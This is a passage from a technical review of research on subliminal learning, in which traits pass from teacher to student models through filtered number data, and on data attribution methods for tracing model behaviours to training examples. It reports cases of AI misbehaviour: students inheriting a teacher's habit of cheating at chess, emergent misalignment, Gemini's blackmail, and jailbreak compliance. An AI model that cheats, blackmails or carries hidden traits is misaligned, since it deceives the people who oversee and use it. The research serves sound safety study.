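The size of the effect varies a lot. Nief and colleagues raised the share of answers in which Qwen2.5-7B named a wolf from 8.9% to 50.4% in their best run with the model's usual system prompt. They found no effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, brought the same model to almost 100% for some animals with three times as many examples. Cloud and colleagues found consistent transfer in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen only for cats, penguins, pandas and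 phoenixes.

Later experiments tested traits other than favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on number sequences, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. This is strong evidence of transfer, because a general drift towards French would have affected both kinds of prompt.

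The filter removes words, but numbers have associations too. A teacher that loves cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe summarise several tests that Cloud and colleagues ran for such hints. Other language models could not identify the trait from the data, and neither could the student's own model when given the examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them. Shuffling the numbers largely removed the effect. A preference also failed to pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, although a hint with an ordinary meaning should work on any model that can learn it.

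### How the signal builds up

If the teacher's prompt changes its numbers at all, the data contain information about the prompt. Liu, Dong and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), measure this information with a *preference gap*:

gap = log P(response | trait prompt) − average log P(response | neutral prompts)

The gap for a single response can be positive or negative, but the average gap over the teacher's own responses is never negative, because it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

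As an invented example, suppose that an owl-loving teacher writes 7 for 12% of its digits and the neutral model writes it for 10%. Each 7 adds log(0.12/0.10) = 0.1823 to the gap, and each other digit subtracts 0.0225. The average is 0.12 × 0.1823 − 0.88 × 0.0225, or about 0.002 *nats* per digit. (A nat is a unit of log probability, and adding one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.) Nobody could recognise the teacher from one ten-digit response, but over 10,000 such responses the gap grows to about 210 nats.

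Liu and colleagues found a similar build-up in training. The correlation between an example's gap and the effect of one update on that example was weak, between 0.05 and 0.27. They then sorted the examples by gap into ten groups and trained one student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement towards the trait was between 0.77 and 0.84. Part of that increase comes from averaging within each group, which removes noise. Still, the result fits the finding in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples.

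### The argument from shared initialization

None of this explains why a student that learns to write more sevens should also start to express a preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the case where teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version assumes a squared-error loss and a teacher whose trait comes from a small change to its weights.

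Let d be that change, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by approximately Jd. The student starts from the original weights and takes one gradient step, with learning rate η, towards the teacher's outputs:

student's step = η JᵀJd

To see whether this step points in the teacher's direction, we take its dot product with d:

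d · (student's step) = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The result is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are about. If d was a small gradient step that lowered some "owl loss", the student's step will also lower that loss or leave it unchanged.

A toy model with two weights shows that a student can move towards its teacher without matching the teacher's change in every weight. Suppose J = (1, 2), so the output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second. The teacher changed its weights by d = (3, −1), which raises its output by 3 − 2 = 1. To raise its own output, the student moves in the direction (1, 2). This moves the second weight the wrong way, but the dot product of (1, 2) and d is 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive, so the student moves towards the teacher overall.

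A student with different initial weights might have J = (−1, 2). It moves in this direction to raise its output. The dot product of this direction with d is −3 − 2 = −5, so the student moves away from the teacher as it learns the same numbers.

The argument therefore gives a guarantee only for shared weights. It does not prove that transfer between different models is impossible, because the dot product could just as well have been positive. The guarantee also covers only one small step and doesn't determine the size of the effect. The idea that a shared initialization is *necessary* came from combining this argument with the failed transfers between models.

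### What does the student learn?

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. An early one was *token entanglement*, in which raising the probability of a number such as 087 also raises the probability of "owl" because the network has too few dimensions to represent all its tokens independently. But Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards understanding subliminal learning* that the preference still transfers when the training data contain no entangled numbers.

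The signal has been traced to *divergence tokens*, the few positions in a number sequence where a teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would write different next tokens. Nief and colleagues report that excluding these positions from the student's training loss stops the trait from transferring. The result shows which part of the data matters, but the link between a digit and an animal remains unexplained.

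Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) try to explain that link in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues averaged the change that the animal prompt makes to the teacher's activations and treated the result as the teacher's vector. They obtained the student's vector by averaging the change that fine-tuning makes to the student's activations. The two vectors became steadily more alike during training.

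They then ran an ablation and a transplant on each vector:

| Vector | Ablation | Transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | With the vector removed while the teacher writes its numbers, almost no preference transfers. | Numbers from a model with the vector and no animal prompt do transfer the preference. |
| Student's | Restoring the original model's value along this vector removes over half of the preference. | Adding the vector to an untrained model produces the preference. |

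The vector also helps predict which animal preferences transfer. In Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's favourite animal, and none of those preferences passed to a student. Across 16 animals, the correlation between steering and transfer was 0.75. Part of this correlation may reflect the strength of the teacher's preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found a similar correlation in a much smaller model, but could no longer detect it after accounting for that strength.

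On this account, a vector for "owl" makes the model talk about owls and also changes unrelated outputs, such as numbers, in a way specific to that model. The filter removes the talk about owls but not the changes to the numbers, and the student reproduces those changes by learning the whole vector.

Hadley and Gultepe agree that the disturbance has no meaning, and tested this by adding random noise to the model's weights and using the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If the numbers carried real associations, the noise should have weakened transfer, but transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. This fits the idea that accidental connections in the weights carry the trait. However, Hadley and Gultepe tried only one version of the test, and they caution that noise may not drive the effect in an unaltered model.

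Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about what the student learns. When they biased the teacher with a steering vector, the student learned to imitate that vector, even at the same layer. When they used a system prompt instead, the student acquired the preference without any such vector. Its activations had low similarity to a vector derived from the request "Tell me about cats", but that vector may not match the effect of a system prompt, so this result alone would not be decisive. They also trained a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers, and it did not transfer the preference. This is harder to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' account, unless Gemma 2B and Llama differ from Qwen in this respect.

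A single vector also does not fully account for the transfer of skills. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. With the best steering vector they could find, accuracy reached 48.8%. For counts outside the training range, the student was right 11.1% of the time, while the steered model was never right. In Blank and colleagues' own experiments, adding the student's vector to Qwen did not fully reproduce the student's preference for cats, so they don't claim that a vector explains everything.

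Nief and colleagues attribute subliminal learning to LoRA. They trained students with LoRA corrections of different ranks and found that transfer was strongest at a middle rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt used in training. A student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of these settings.

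The peak at a middle rank may depend on the learning rate. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that transfer falls steadily from rank 1 to rank 256 when the learning rate is tuned separately for each rank. Full fine-tuning produced no transfer in that study either, at least with 25,800 examples. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), however, students generated more images of cats after full fine-tuning on numbers from a cat-loving teacher.

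### Which parts of "the same model" matter?

When a preference passes from Qwen to Qwen but not from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, the failure could be due to differences in the initial weights, the pretraining text, the order of that text, the size or the architecture. Tang and colleagues varied these properties one at a time as far as possible. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, and PolyPythia, a set of repeated training runs with different random seeds. To test differences in the pretraining text, they used billion-parameter OLMo models.

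Tang and colleagues used base models, which can't reliably follow a system prompt, so they fine-tuned the teachers to prefer an animal. The teachers generated number sequences, and the students were trained on them with many combinations of settings. Tang and colleagues scored each student by the probability it assigned to the animal's name as the next token after a question about preferences. They trained control students on numbers from the original base model.

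The released PolyPythia models that were supposed to differ only in their initial weights turned out to have the same initial weights, so Tang and colleagues had to pretrain two new models for this comparison.

The measure was the number of students that gave the animal a higher probability than the highest-scoring control did. By chance, this would rarely happen in more than about 6% of runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
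|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Larger differences** | | |
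| Different size (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row, so teacher and student don't need to share any of these properties. Sharing the whole model still makes a large difference. In Pythia, shared initial weights helped more than a shared data order, which fits the mathematical argument. But in OLMo, shared initial weights helped no more than shared pretraining text.

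The medians overstate the gains between different models because they leave out every run that failed to beat the controls. Tang and colleagues also note that the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often needed long training that damaged the student's general ability to predict text. The training did hardly any of this damage in OLMo.

Transfer between models also raises the question of whether the numbers carry meaning. Tang and colleagues built artificial sequences by drawing numbers at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each one. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. So the order of the numbers matters much less in Pythia than in the chat models that other researchers had tested by shuffling the numbers. Models trained on similar text may share some weak associations between numbers and animals,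 in which case part of the signal would have a meaning after all.

In a second set of experiments, students learned from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities instead of its sampled numbers. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, often as strongly as within one model. But these lists include the probability of the word "bear", so the training signal contains the trait even if the text does not. With the animal names removed from the loss, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. The results with sampled numbers are better evidence that a hidden signal can cross between models.

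### Good teachers and good students

Tang and colleagues also tested transfer between checkpoints of a single pretraining run. When the teacher and student came from the same checkpoint, transfer stayed weak for most of pretraining and then rose sharply. The early teachers already had a near-perfect preference for their animal, so a weak preference in the teacher does not explain the weak early transfer.

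To find the reason, they combined every teacher with every student from 13 checkpoints. Early teachers with early students transferred little. With a late teacher, transfer generally increased with the age of the student, and with a late student it increased with the age of the teacher. A simple product described most of the results:

transfer ≈ teacher's ability to transmit × student's ability to acquire × a correction for how close the checkpoints are

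This formula explained 90% to 97% of the variation in combinations that Tang and colleagues had not used to fit it. The ability to teach and the ability to learn need not develop together. Teachers from the Pythia-160M checkpoint at step 85,000 affected students from later checkpoints more than students from their own checkpoint, who learned little from any teacher.

A failed transfer therefore does not show that the data lack a signal, because the student may be unable to acquire it.

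### Earlier claims and the case of Gemini

The results of Tang and colleagues contradict Hadley and Gultepe's claim that teacher and student must share their initialization. Nief and colleagues called the effect a LoRA artefact, but Tang and colleagues also found it in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning. That experiment used plain gradient descent, which contradicts Blank and colleagues' view that an adaptive optimizer such as Adam is necessary. Nief and colleagues had already seen transfer with plain gradient descent under LoRA, given a suitable learning rate.

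The experiments are only partly comparable. Most of the earlier ones used chat models with several billion parameters, a fixed training budget and teachers biased by a prompt, and they measured the students' actual answers. Tang and colleagues used far smaller base models, fine-tuned teachers, thousands of training runs and a more sensitive score. One positive result refutes a claim that something is required, so those claims are wrong as general statements, though they may still hold for ordinary experiments with chat models. Liu and colleagues found substantially weaker transfer between different models than within one, using larger chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

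This weakens Google DeepMind's reason for doubting that subliminal learning explains Gemini's date confusion and blackmail, which is that its teacher and student had different initial weights. Different weights make subliminal transfer less likely and probably weaker, but don't rule it out. The prompts in that experiment also covered many subjects, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that recent work has found transfer across models when prompts are this broad.

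Subliminal learning is not the best explanation for the response swaps, because the responses that controlled date confusion mentioned dates. It more plausibly explains the doubt that remained after the team deleted those responses. To test this, the team could have two versions of the same Gemini teacher, one with the doubt and one without, answer prompts unrelated to dates. The original swaps compared Gemini with different models, whose responses differed in many other ways.

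### Separating transfer from drift

Fine-tuning on any data can change a model's answers to open questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained student models on numbers from a teacher that cheated at computer chess. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers without the habit did so in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers seems, if anything, to reduce cheating. Comparing the cheating teacher's students only with the original model would therefore have slightly understated the transfer.

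In other cases such drift can look like transfer. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained 30 students, each on numbers from a teacher that loved a different colour. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoured blue. After 43 steps, the probability of blue had fallen in 29 of the 30 students, while most other colours had gained. A researcher who tested only an emerald teacher and saw its student's preference for emerald rise might have mistaken this general shift for transfer.

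Zhao and Zhong separate the two with a *trait-transfer matrix*. Each row is a teacher's trait, each column is a possible answer, and each cell is the student's average gain in log probability for that answer compared with the original model. Drift that affects all students alike raises or lowers a whole column. If one student changes more than the others on every answer, its whole row shifts. *Double-centering* removes both:

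centred gain = gain − row average − column average + average of the whole matrix

In this invented example the gains are in nats, with the centred gains in brackets:

| Teacher's trait | Owl | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owl** | 4 (0) | 1 (0) | −2 (0) |
| **Dog** | 5 (0) | 4 (2) | −3 (−2) |
| **Cat** | 3 (0) | −2 (−2) | −1 (2) |

The owl teacher's student gains 4 nats on "owl", but the owl column averages 4, so the student gains no more than numbers from these teachers would give it on average. The cat teacher's student becomes less likely to say "cat", but the other two students lose even more on "cat". After centering, the cat teacher shows as much transfer as the dog teacher: −1 − 0 − (−2) + 1 = 2.

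Centred gains are relative to the other traits in the matrix. They add up to zero in every row and column, so a negative value doesn't prove that a teacher suppressed an answer. If several teachers transfer the same preference, centring removes part of that transfer as if it were drift. A control student trained on neutral numbers helps because its scores don't depend on which traits the researchers chose.

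The matrix also shows transfer that a test for only the teacher's trait would miss. Zhao and Zhong trained a student on numbers from a teacher that loved vermilion. The student's log-probability for "vermilion" was only 0.16 nats higher than a control student's, which makes the word about 1.2 times as likely. The increase was 6.21 nats for "scarlet" and 10.89 nats for "red", which makes "red" more than 50,000 times as likely.

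Zhao and Zhong examined 30 combinations of model, type of trait and training data, with 30 teachers in each. In 678 of these 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. This count is based on gains before centering, so drift may explain some of these cases. After centering, in all 30 combinations, answers from the same group as the teacher's trait, such as other shades of red, still gained more on average than answers from other groups.

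The pattern across the trait-transfer matrix gives some support to Blank and colleagues' account. In twelve settings with Qwen, Zhao and Zhong added each teacher's steering vector to the untrained model and compared the resulting changes with the matrix. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.81, compared with −0.13 to 0.44 for three measures based on entangled numbers. Correlations can't show that the vectors cause the transfer, but these suggest that a student of the vermilion teacher may end up preferring red because the vermilion vector pushes the model towards red.

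## Can data attribution find the training examples responsible?

Google DeepMind found the responses behind Gemini's date confusion by guessing which prompts mattered. *Data attribution* instead calculates a score for every training example that estimates how much the example contributed to a behaviour. Researchers can then rank the dataset by score, read the top examples and remove them.

The most direct way to score an example is to retrain the model without it. Scoring 25,000 examples this way takes 25,000 training runs, and removing one example usually changes the model less than changing the random seed does. Practical methods therefore estimate the scores from one or two trained models.

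### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how a behaviour would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. Suppose that training has reached a minimum of the total loss, where the total gradient is zero. Raising the weight of example z by a small amount ε adds ε times the gradient of that example's loss, and the model's weights must shift until the total is zero again. The size of the shift depends on the *Hessian* H, a matrix that records how much the gradient changes when each weight changes:

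change in weights = −ε H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on z)

Let φ be a score for the behaviour, such as the log probability of a flattering answer. Its gradient converts the change in the weights into a change in the behaviour, and dividing by ε gives:

influence of z on φ = −(gradient of φ)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on z)

A positive value means that more weight on z would strengthen the behaviour, so removing z should weaken it.

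The inverse Hessian scales down weight changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. In a hypothetical model with two weights, the total loss has a curvature of 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second, so H⁻¹ divides the first component of a gradient by 100 and leaves the second unchanged. The gradient of φ is (1, 1). Example A has the loss gradient (−3, 0), and example B has (0, −1). Without the inverse Hessian, A scores 3 and B scores 1. Including it lowers A's score to 0.03 and leaves B's unchanged, because the other examples strongly constrain the first weight and A can barely change it.

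For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Researchers mostly use an approximation called *EK-FAC*, which *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) describes briefly. It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's part of the Hessian using two much smaller matrices, one summarising the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each of these matrices has 16.8 million entries, while the layer's exact part of the Hessian would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along the directions that the two matrices define.

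The formula itself is also approximate. It is derived for a model trained to a minimum, but language model training normally stops before reaching one. It also describes a tiny change in the weight of one example, while a filter removes thousands of examples at once.

Researchers also have to express the behaviour as a quantity with a gradient. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain *emergent misalignment*, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. They had a misaligned model answer each of 44 questions ten times, and had another model score the answers. They weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between its score and the average for that question, which largely cancels out whatever the answers have in common, such as being in English.

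### Scores from activations and from a judge

For an informal post of July 2026, Rosser and Lee compared EK-FAC with three kinds of score that need no gradients.

The first is a *probe*. A larger Olmo model wrote responses that clearly showed the behaviour and responses that clearly lacked it. Rosser and Lee recorded the activations on both and fitted a logistic regression to separate them, which gives a direction w in the space of activations. The score is:

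probe score = w · (average activations on the example − average over all examples)

The second method compares activations before and after fine-tuning. It averages the change on prompts that bring out the behaviour, then measures how far the change on each training example points in the same direction. In the third method, a language model judge rates every example from −5 to 5 on how strongly the response could promote the behaviour, even if the subject is unrelated.

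Probes may seem unrelated to influence functions, but Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive one from the other. They take φ to be the activation along a direction v. They then replace the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignore how the weights link the activations on one input to those on another. What remains is the dot product of v with the direction in which the example's loss pushes the activations. That direction runs roughly from the response the model would have written to the response in the training data:

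projection difference = v · (activations on the training response − activations on the model's own response)

Leaving out the model's own response gives a score much like the probe's. This saves time but can rank an example highly even if the model would have answered the same way without training on it. For 1,000 examples, influence functions took 1,161 seconds, even without calculating the inverse Hessian. The projection difference took 142 seconds, and the simplest score took 57.

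The shortcuts work less well when the training data look very different from the behaviour. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that included mathematical solutions with deliberate mistakes, which made the models more "evil" in conversation. The simplest score sometimes failed entirely to identify the examples responsible.

### Removing the top-scored examples and retraining

Attribution scores are only estimates, so the important test is an ablation. The researcher removes the top-scored examples, retrains the model from the same starting point, and compares it with a model retrained after removing the same number of random examples. Without this control, the researcher could mistake the effect of training on less data for the effect of removing those particular examples.

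A useful starting point is a case where the responsible data are known. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented facts, which a model can have learned only from the documents that state them. Rosser and Lee used emergent misalignment. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove. After retraining without those examples, they asked each model eight questions, 100 times each, and counted the misaligned answers.

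| Method | Finance examples removed | Ordinary examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation change | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge did as well as a filter that was given the source of every example. EK-FAC beat random removal by only 1.8 percentage points, which is about one standard error with 800 answers per model.

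Removing more harmful examples did not always reduce misalignment more. Filtering with EK-FAC removed 191 more finance examples than the activation method, but left about twice as much misalignment. Some finance examples may therefore contribute more to misalignment than others, although variation between training runs could also explain some of the gap.

Paulo and colleagues examined such differences directly, using 5,900 examples of bad career advice and similar sets of automotive and educational advice. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on the career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. They then removed 20% of the examples in different ways and trained each version 12 times with different seeds and data orders:

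- Random removal barely changed the rate.
- Removing the most influential examples lowered it to about 40%.
- Removing the least influential examples raised it to almost 55%.

Every example in the set was harmful, so a filter that only separates good advice from bad could not have produced this result. WildGuard, a model that classifies harmful text, was also much less useful for ranking the examples. Removing the ones it scored as most harmful made no significant difference.

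Paulo and colleagues also checked the middle of the ranking by dividing the examples into ten groups by influence and training a model on each. Misalignment generally rose with influence, from about 20 percentage points below that of a model trained on a random tenth of the data to about 20 points above it. Part of this difference reflects how well each model learned the narrow task. A model trained on the least influential fifth gave bad advice in the original domain slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on all the data.

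It is still unclear what makes an example influential. Confident and plainly wrong advice tended to score higher for influence, but selecting examples by such qualities changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence. Like sufficiency, influence also depends partly on the model. Rankings from repeated runs of one model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, while those from different models correlated mostly at 0.3 to 0.6 for automotive advice and sometimes negatively for the other two subjects.

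### Tests on real post-training data

Attribution is easier on artificial mixtures than on real datasets, where nobody has labelled the responsible examples. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by the interpretability company Goodfire, used a fault in the released OLMo 2 7B. The model refuses certain harmful requests after SFT, but after preference tuning it complies with many of them if the user adds a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

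Goodfire collected 150 prompts on which the two versions differed, had the SFT model process both responses, and used the average difference between the resulting activations as the probe. It calculated the same kind of difference between the accepted and rejected responses in every training example and ranked the examples by how closely this difference matched the probe. In the top examples, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused.

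Removing the 30,000 examples the probe ranked highest, out of 378,000, reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than removing the same number chosen by a judge or a gradient method. With the smallest removals, however, the judge and the gradient method both did better than the probe. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the top-ranked examples reduced the behaviour by 78% but slightly lowered the model's mathematics score. Twenty models had written the responses, and leaving out the data from the four worst reduced the behaviour by 84%.

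In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied a gradient method to Tulu 3, a public SFT dataset with 939,343 examples. They dropped the Hessian and calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of a small Qwen model, so scoring took about an hour on eight processors. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe responses and trained three models on the rest. They tested each model on harmful requests, appending strings of characters optimised to make it comply.

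| Model | Success of the attack, all data | After filtering by a judge | After filtering by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Filtering by gradients also beat random removal. It did better than the judge here, whereas the judge did better in the finance experiment. A judge can easily spot risky financial advice because it looks harmful, but most examples in Tulu 3 look harmless, so a judge has little evidence to use. Reddy and colleagues noticed that the removed examples included many failed program runs and arithmetic word problems, but they do not claim that these features cause unsafe behaviour.

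A single small model scored the examples for all three recipients, which seems to conflict with the model-specific rankings of Paulo and colleagues. But the tasks differ, and rankings from different models may broadly match on which examples in a large, varied dataset weaken safety while differing in the order they give to a narrow set where every example is harmful.

### Filtering seven behaviours out of Olmo 3

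Rosser and Lee then applied their four methods to ordinary SFT data. Retraining took most of the compute, so they used a reduced version of Olmo's training. They started from the Olmo 3 7B base model after midtraining and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the SFT dataset for the reasoning version of Olmo.

They chose seven behaviours that the resulting model showed more than the base model:

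- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- mentioning ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the positions of the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour and method, they removed the top 10% of the examples and retrained, then did the same with the top 25%. Another language model graded the answers to 100 questions per behaviour.

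No method reliably beat random removal, except on refusal. The probe also appeared to beat it on ethical frameworks, but the resulting model behaved like the base model on all the other tests too, so the training run had probably failed to produce an assistant. For both-sides framing, Rosser and Lee also removed increasing amounts of data, following the judge's ranking. The behaviour declined, but never faster than with random removal.

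The result for validating feelings shows that the visible content of the examples mattered little. Only 50 examples, about 0.2%, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and 1.2% contained the word "feeling". A filter that removed 2,500 examples could have removed all of these, yet the model still told users that their feelings were valid as often as before.

Rosser and Lee tested formatting more directly by deleting every pair of asterisks that marks bold type in the training data. This test does not depend on the attribution scores, because it removes bold type from every example. The share of answers with bold type did not fall.

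They also trained the base model on only one category of data, either coding problems or science and reasoning problems. Almost all the behaviours still appeared, but bold type and validation of feelings were weaker than after training on the full mixture, and refusal did not increase.

Rosser and Lee therefore tested the opposite intervention on refusal. They added to the coding data the quarter of the examples that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. Refusal returned and reached a higher level than in the model trained without the top 10%. This is a successful transplant of data into the coding-only model. A further control, with the same number of random examples added, would show whether refusal depends on these particular examples or would return with any broader mixture.

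The experiment has limits. Only 49% of the reduced model's answers were usable as assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3. A test of 100 questions can also miss a small advantage over random removal. The judge's prompt mainly covered compliance, deference and hedging, whatever behaviour was being tested, so it was poorly suited to detecting bold type. But these limits cannot easily explain why training on code alone produced most of the behaviours.

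### Why removing the right examples may not help

Even a good ranking can fail if a model needs few examples to learn a behaviour. Suppose, as an invention, that its strength depends on the number n of relevant examples:

behaviour = 1 − exp(−n/250)

| Relevant examples left | Strength of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100% |
| 1,250 | 99% |
| 500 | 86% |
| 250 | 63% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 0 | 0% |

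If a dataset of 25,000 contains 2,500 relevant examples, a filter that removes 10% of the data could in principle remove them all. If it removes half of them, 99% of the behaviour remains, which is indistinguishable from the result of random removal in any practical test. If it removes 90% of them, 63% of the behaviour still remains. If the dataset contains 10,000 relevant examples, even a perfect ranking fails, because removing 25% of the data leaves 3,750 of them.

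Saturation also makes the scores less reliable, for the reason Google DeepMind gave when contrasting attribution with swapping. On this curve, the first relevant example adds 0.4 percentage points, but with 2,500 examples already present, one more adds about 0.00002 points. When all the relevant examples score this close to zero, approximation errors can determine their ranking.

Paulo and colleagues saw saturation in practice. Training on a random 5% of their harmful examples (295 of 5,900) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. The invented curve is too simple to explain all their results, because it treats all relevant examples as equal. Removing the most influential fifth lowered misalignment while removing the least influential fifth raised it, so the mixture of examples matters as well as the number.

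When nearly every example in a dataset contains a little of the signal, scoring single tokens may work better than scoring whole examples. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that filtering tokens worked much better than filtering whole samples. Filtering the tokens that EK-FAC selected worked nearly as well as filtering the divergence tokens described earlier. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for attribution, gives an example where the signal is visible in the text. Its developers fine-tuned a model on texts about hazardous biology, then retrained it without the 10% of tokens that most supported this knowledge. The loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when tokens were removed at random.

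### Taught by the data or brought out by it?

Saturation alone does not explain the coding-only result, because coding problems contain no obvious lessons about politics or feelings. Rosser and Lee consider two explanations. SFT may teach the behaviours through weak signals in almost all the examples, or the base model may already have learned an assistant character with these behaviours, which SFT of nearly any kind brings out.

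Filtering would fail under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If SFT teaches the behaviour through many examples that each contribute a little, a developer could rewrite all the responses with a different teacher. If the character comes from earlier training, the developer may have to change the pretraining or midtraining data.

Olmo's training history makes the second explanation plausible. Besides instructions and reasoning traces, the midtraining data included a collection of assistant responses that the developers later reused for SFT.

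Rosser and Lee tested whether the base model already had the behaviours but seemed to lack them because it often failed to answer properly. Only 14.5% of its responses were usable as answers from an assistant. In one test, they looked only at these responses. In another, they started the model's reasoning with "Okay", a common opening for such reasoning. Both changes made the base model's results more like the fine-tuned model's, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. Those behaviours had looked like products of SFT mainly because the base model so often failed to answer as an assistant.

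In another test, the researchers cut off responses from the published Olmo 3 just before a behaviour appeared, then had both that model and the base model continue the text. Most behaviours also appeared in the base model's continuations, but validating feelings and refusal seemed to come from SFT.

| Behaviour | After training on code alone | Gap when the base model answers as an assistant | Effect of removing top-scored examples |
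|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, ethical frameworks, liberal lean, China-friendly answers | present | shrinks or closes | no reliable effect |
| Bold type | weaker | partly remains | no reliable effect |
| Validating feelings | weaker | partly remains | no reliable effect |
| Refusal | no increase | partly remains | reduced |

The evidence favours the second explanation for most of the seven behaviours. One exception is validating feelings, which SFT seems to teach. Removing the examples most connected with it had no effect, as we would expect if the teaching were spread across many examples. Bold type is harder to classify because the model used it even after training on data without any, so it must have had the habit already or inferred it from the remaining style of the responses.

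Rosser and Lee also repeated the training from the checkpoint before midtraining, and most of the behaviours still appeared after four times as much training. Filtering worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings, and training on a narrow subject produced less of the assistant's behaviour. These results suggest that midtraining strengthens the assistant character but isn't its only source. The rest could come from pretraining text that contains conversations with chatbots, or from diffuse teaching during the longer SFT.

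The successes on real data fit the same division. The fault that Goodfire studied, the attacks on models trained on Tulu 3 and the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter all concern whether a model complies with harmful requests. This behaviour depends on examples containing such requests, which are a limited part of the data and can train a model either to comply or to refuse. A general assistant manner isn't confined to a limited set of examples in this way. However, Goodfire's result comes from preference tuning, and *Probe-Based Data Attribution* lists SFT among the training methods on which its approach had not been tested.

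### Tracing a behaviour to pretraining text

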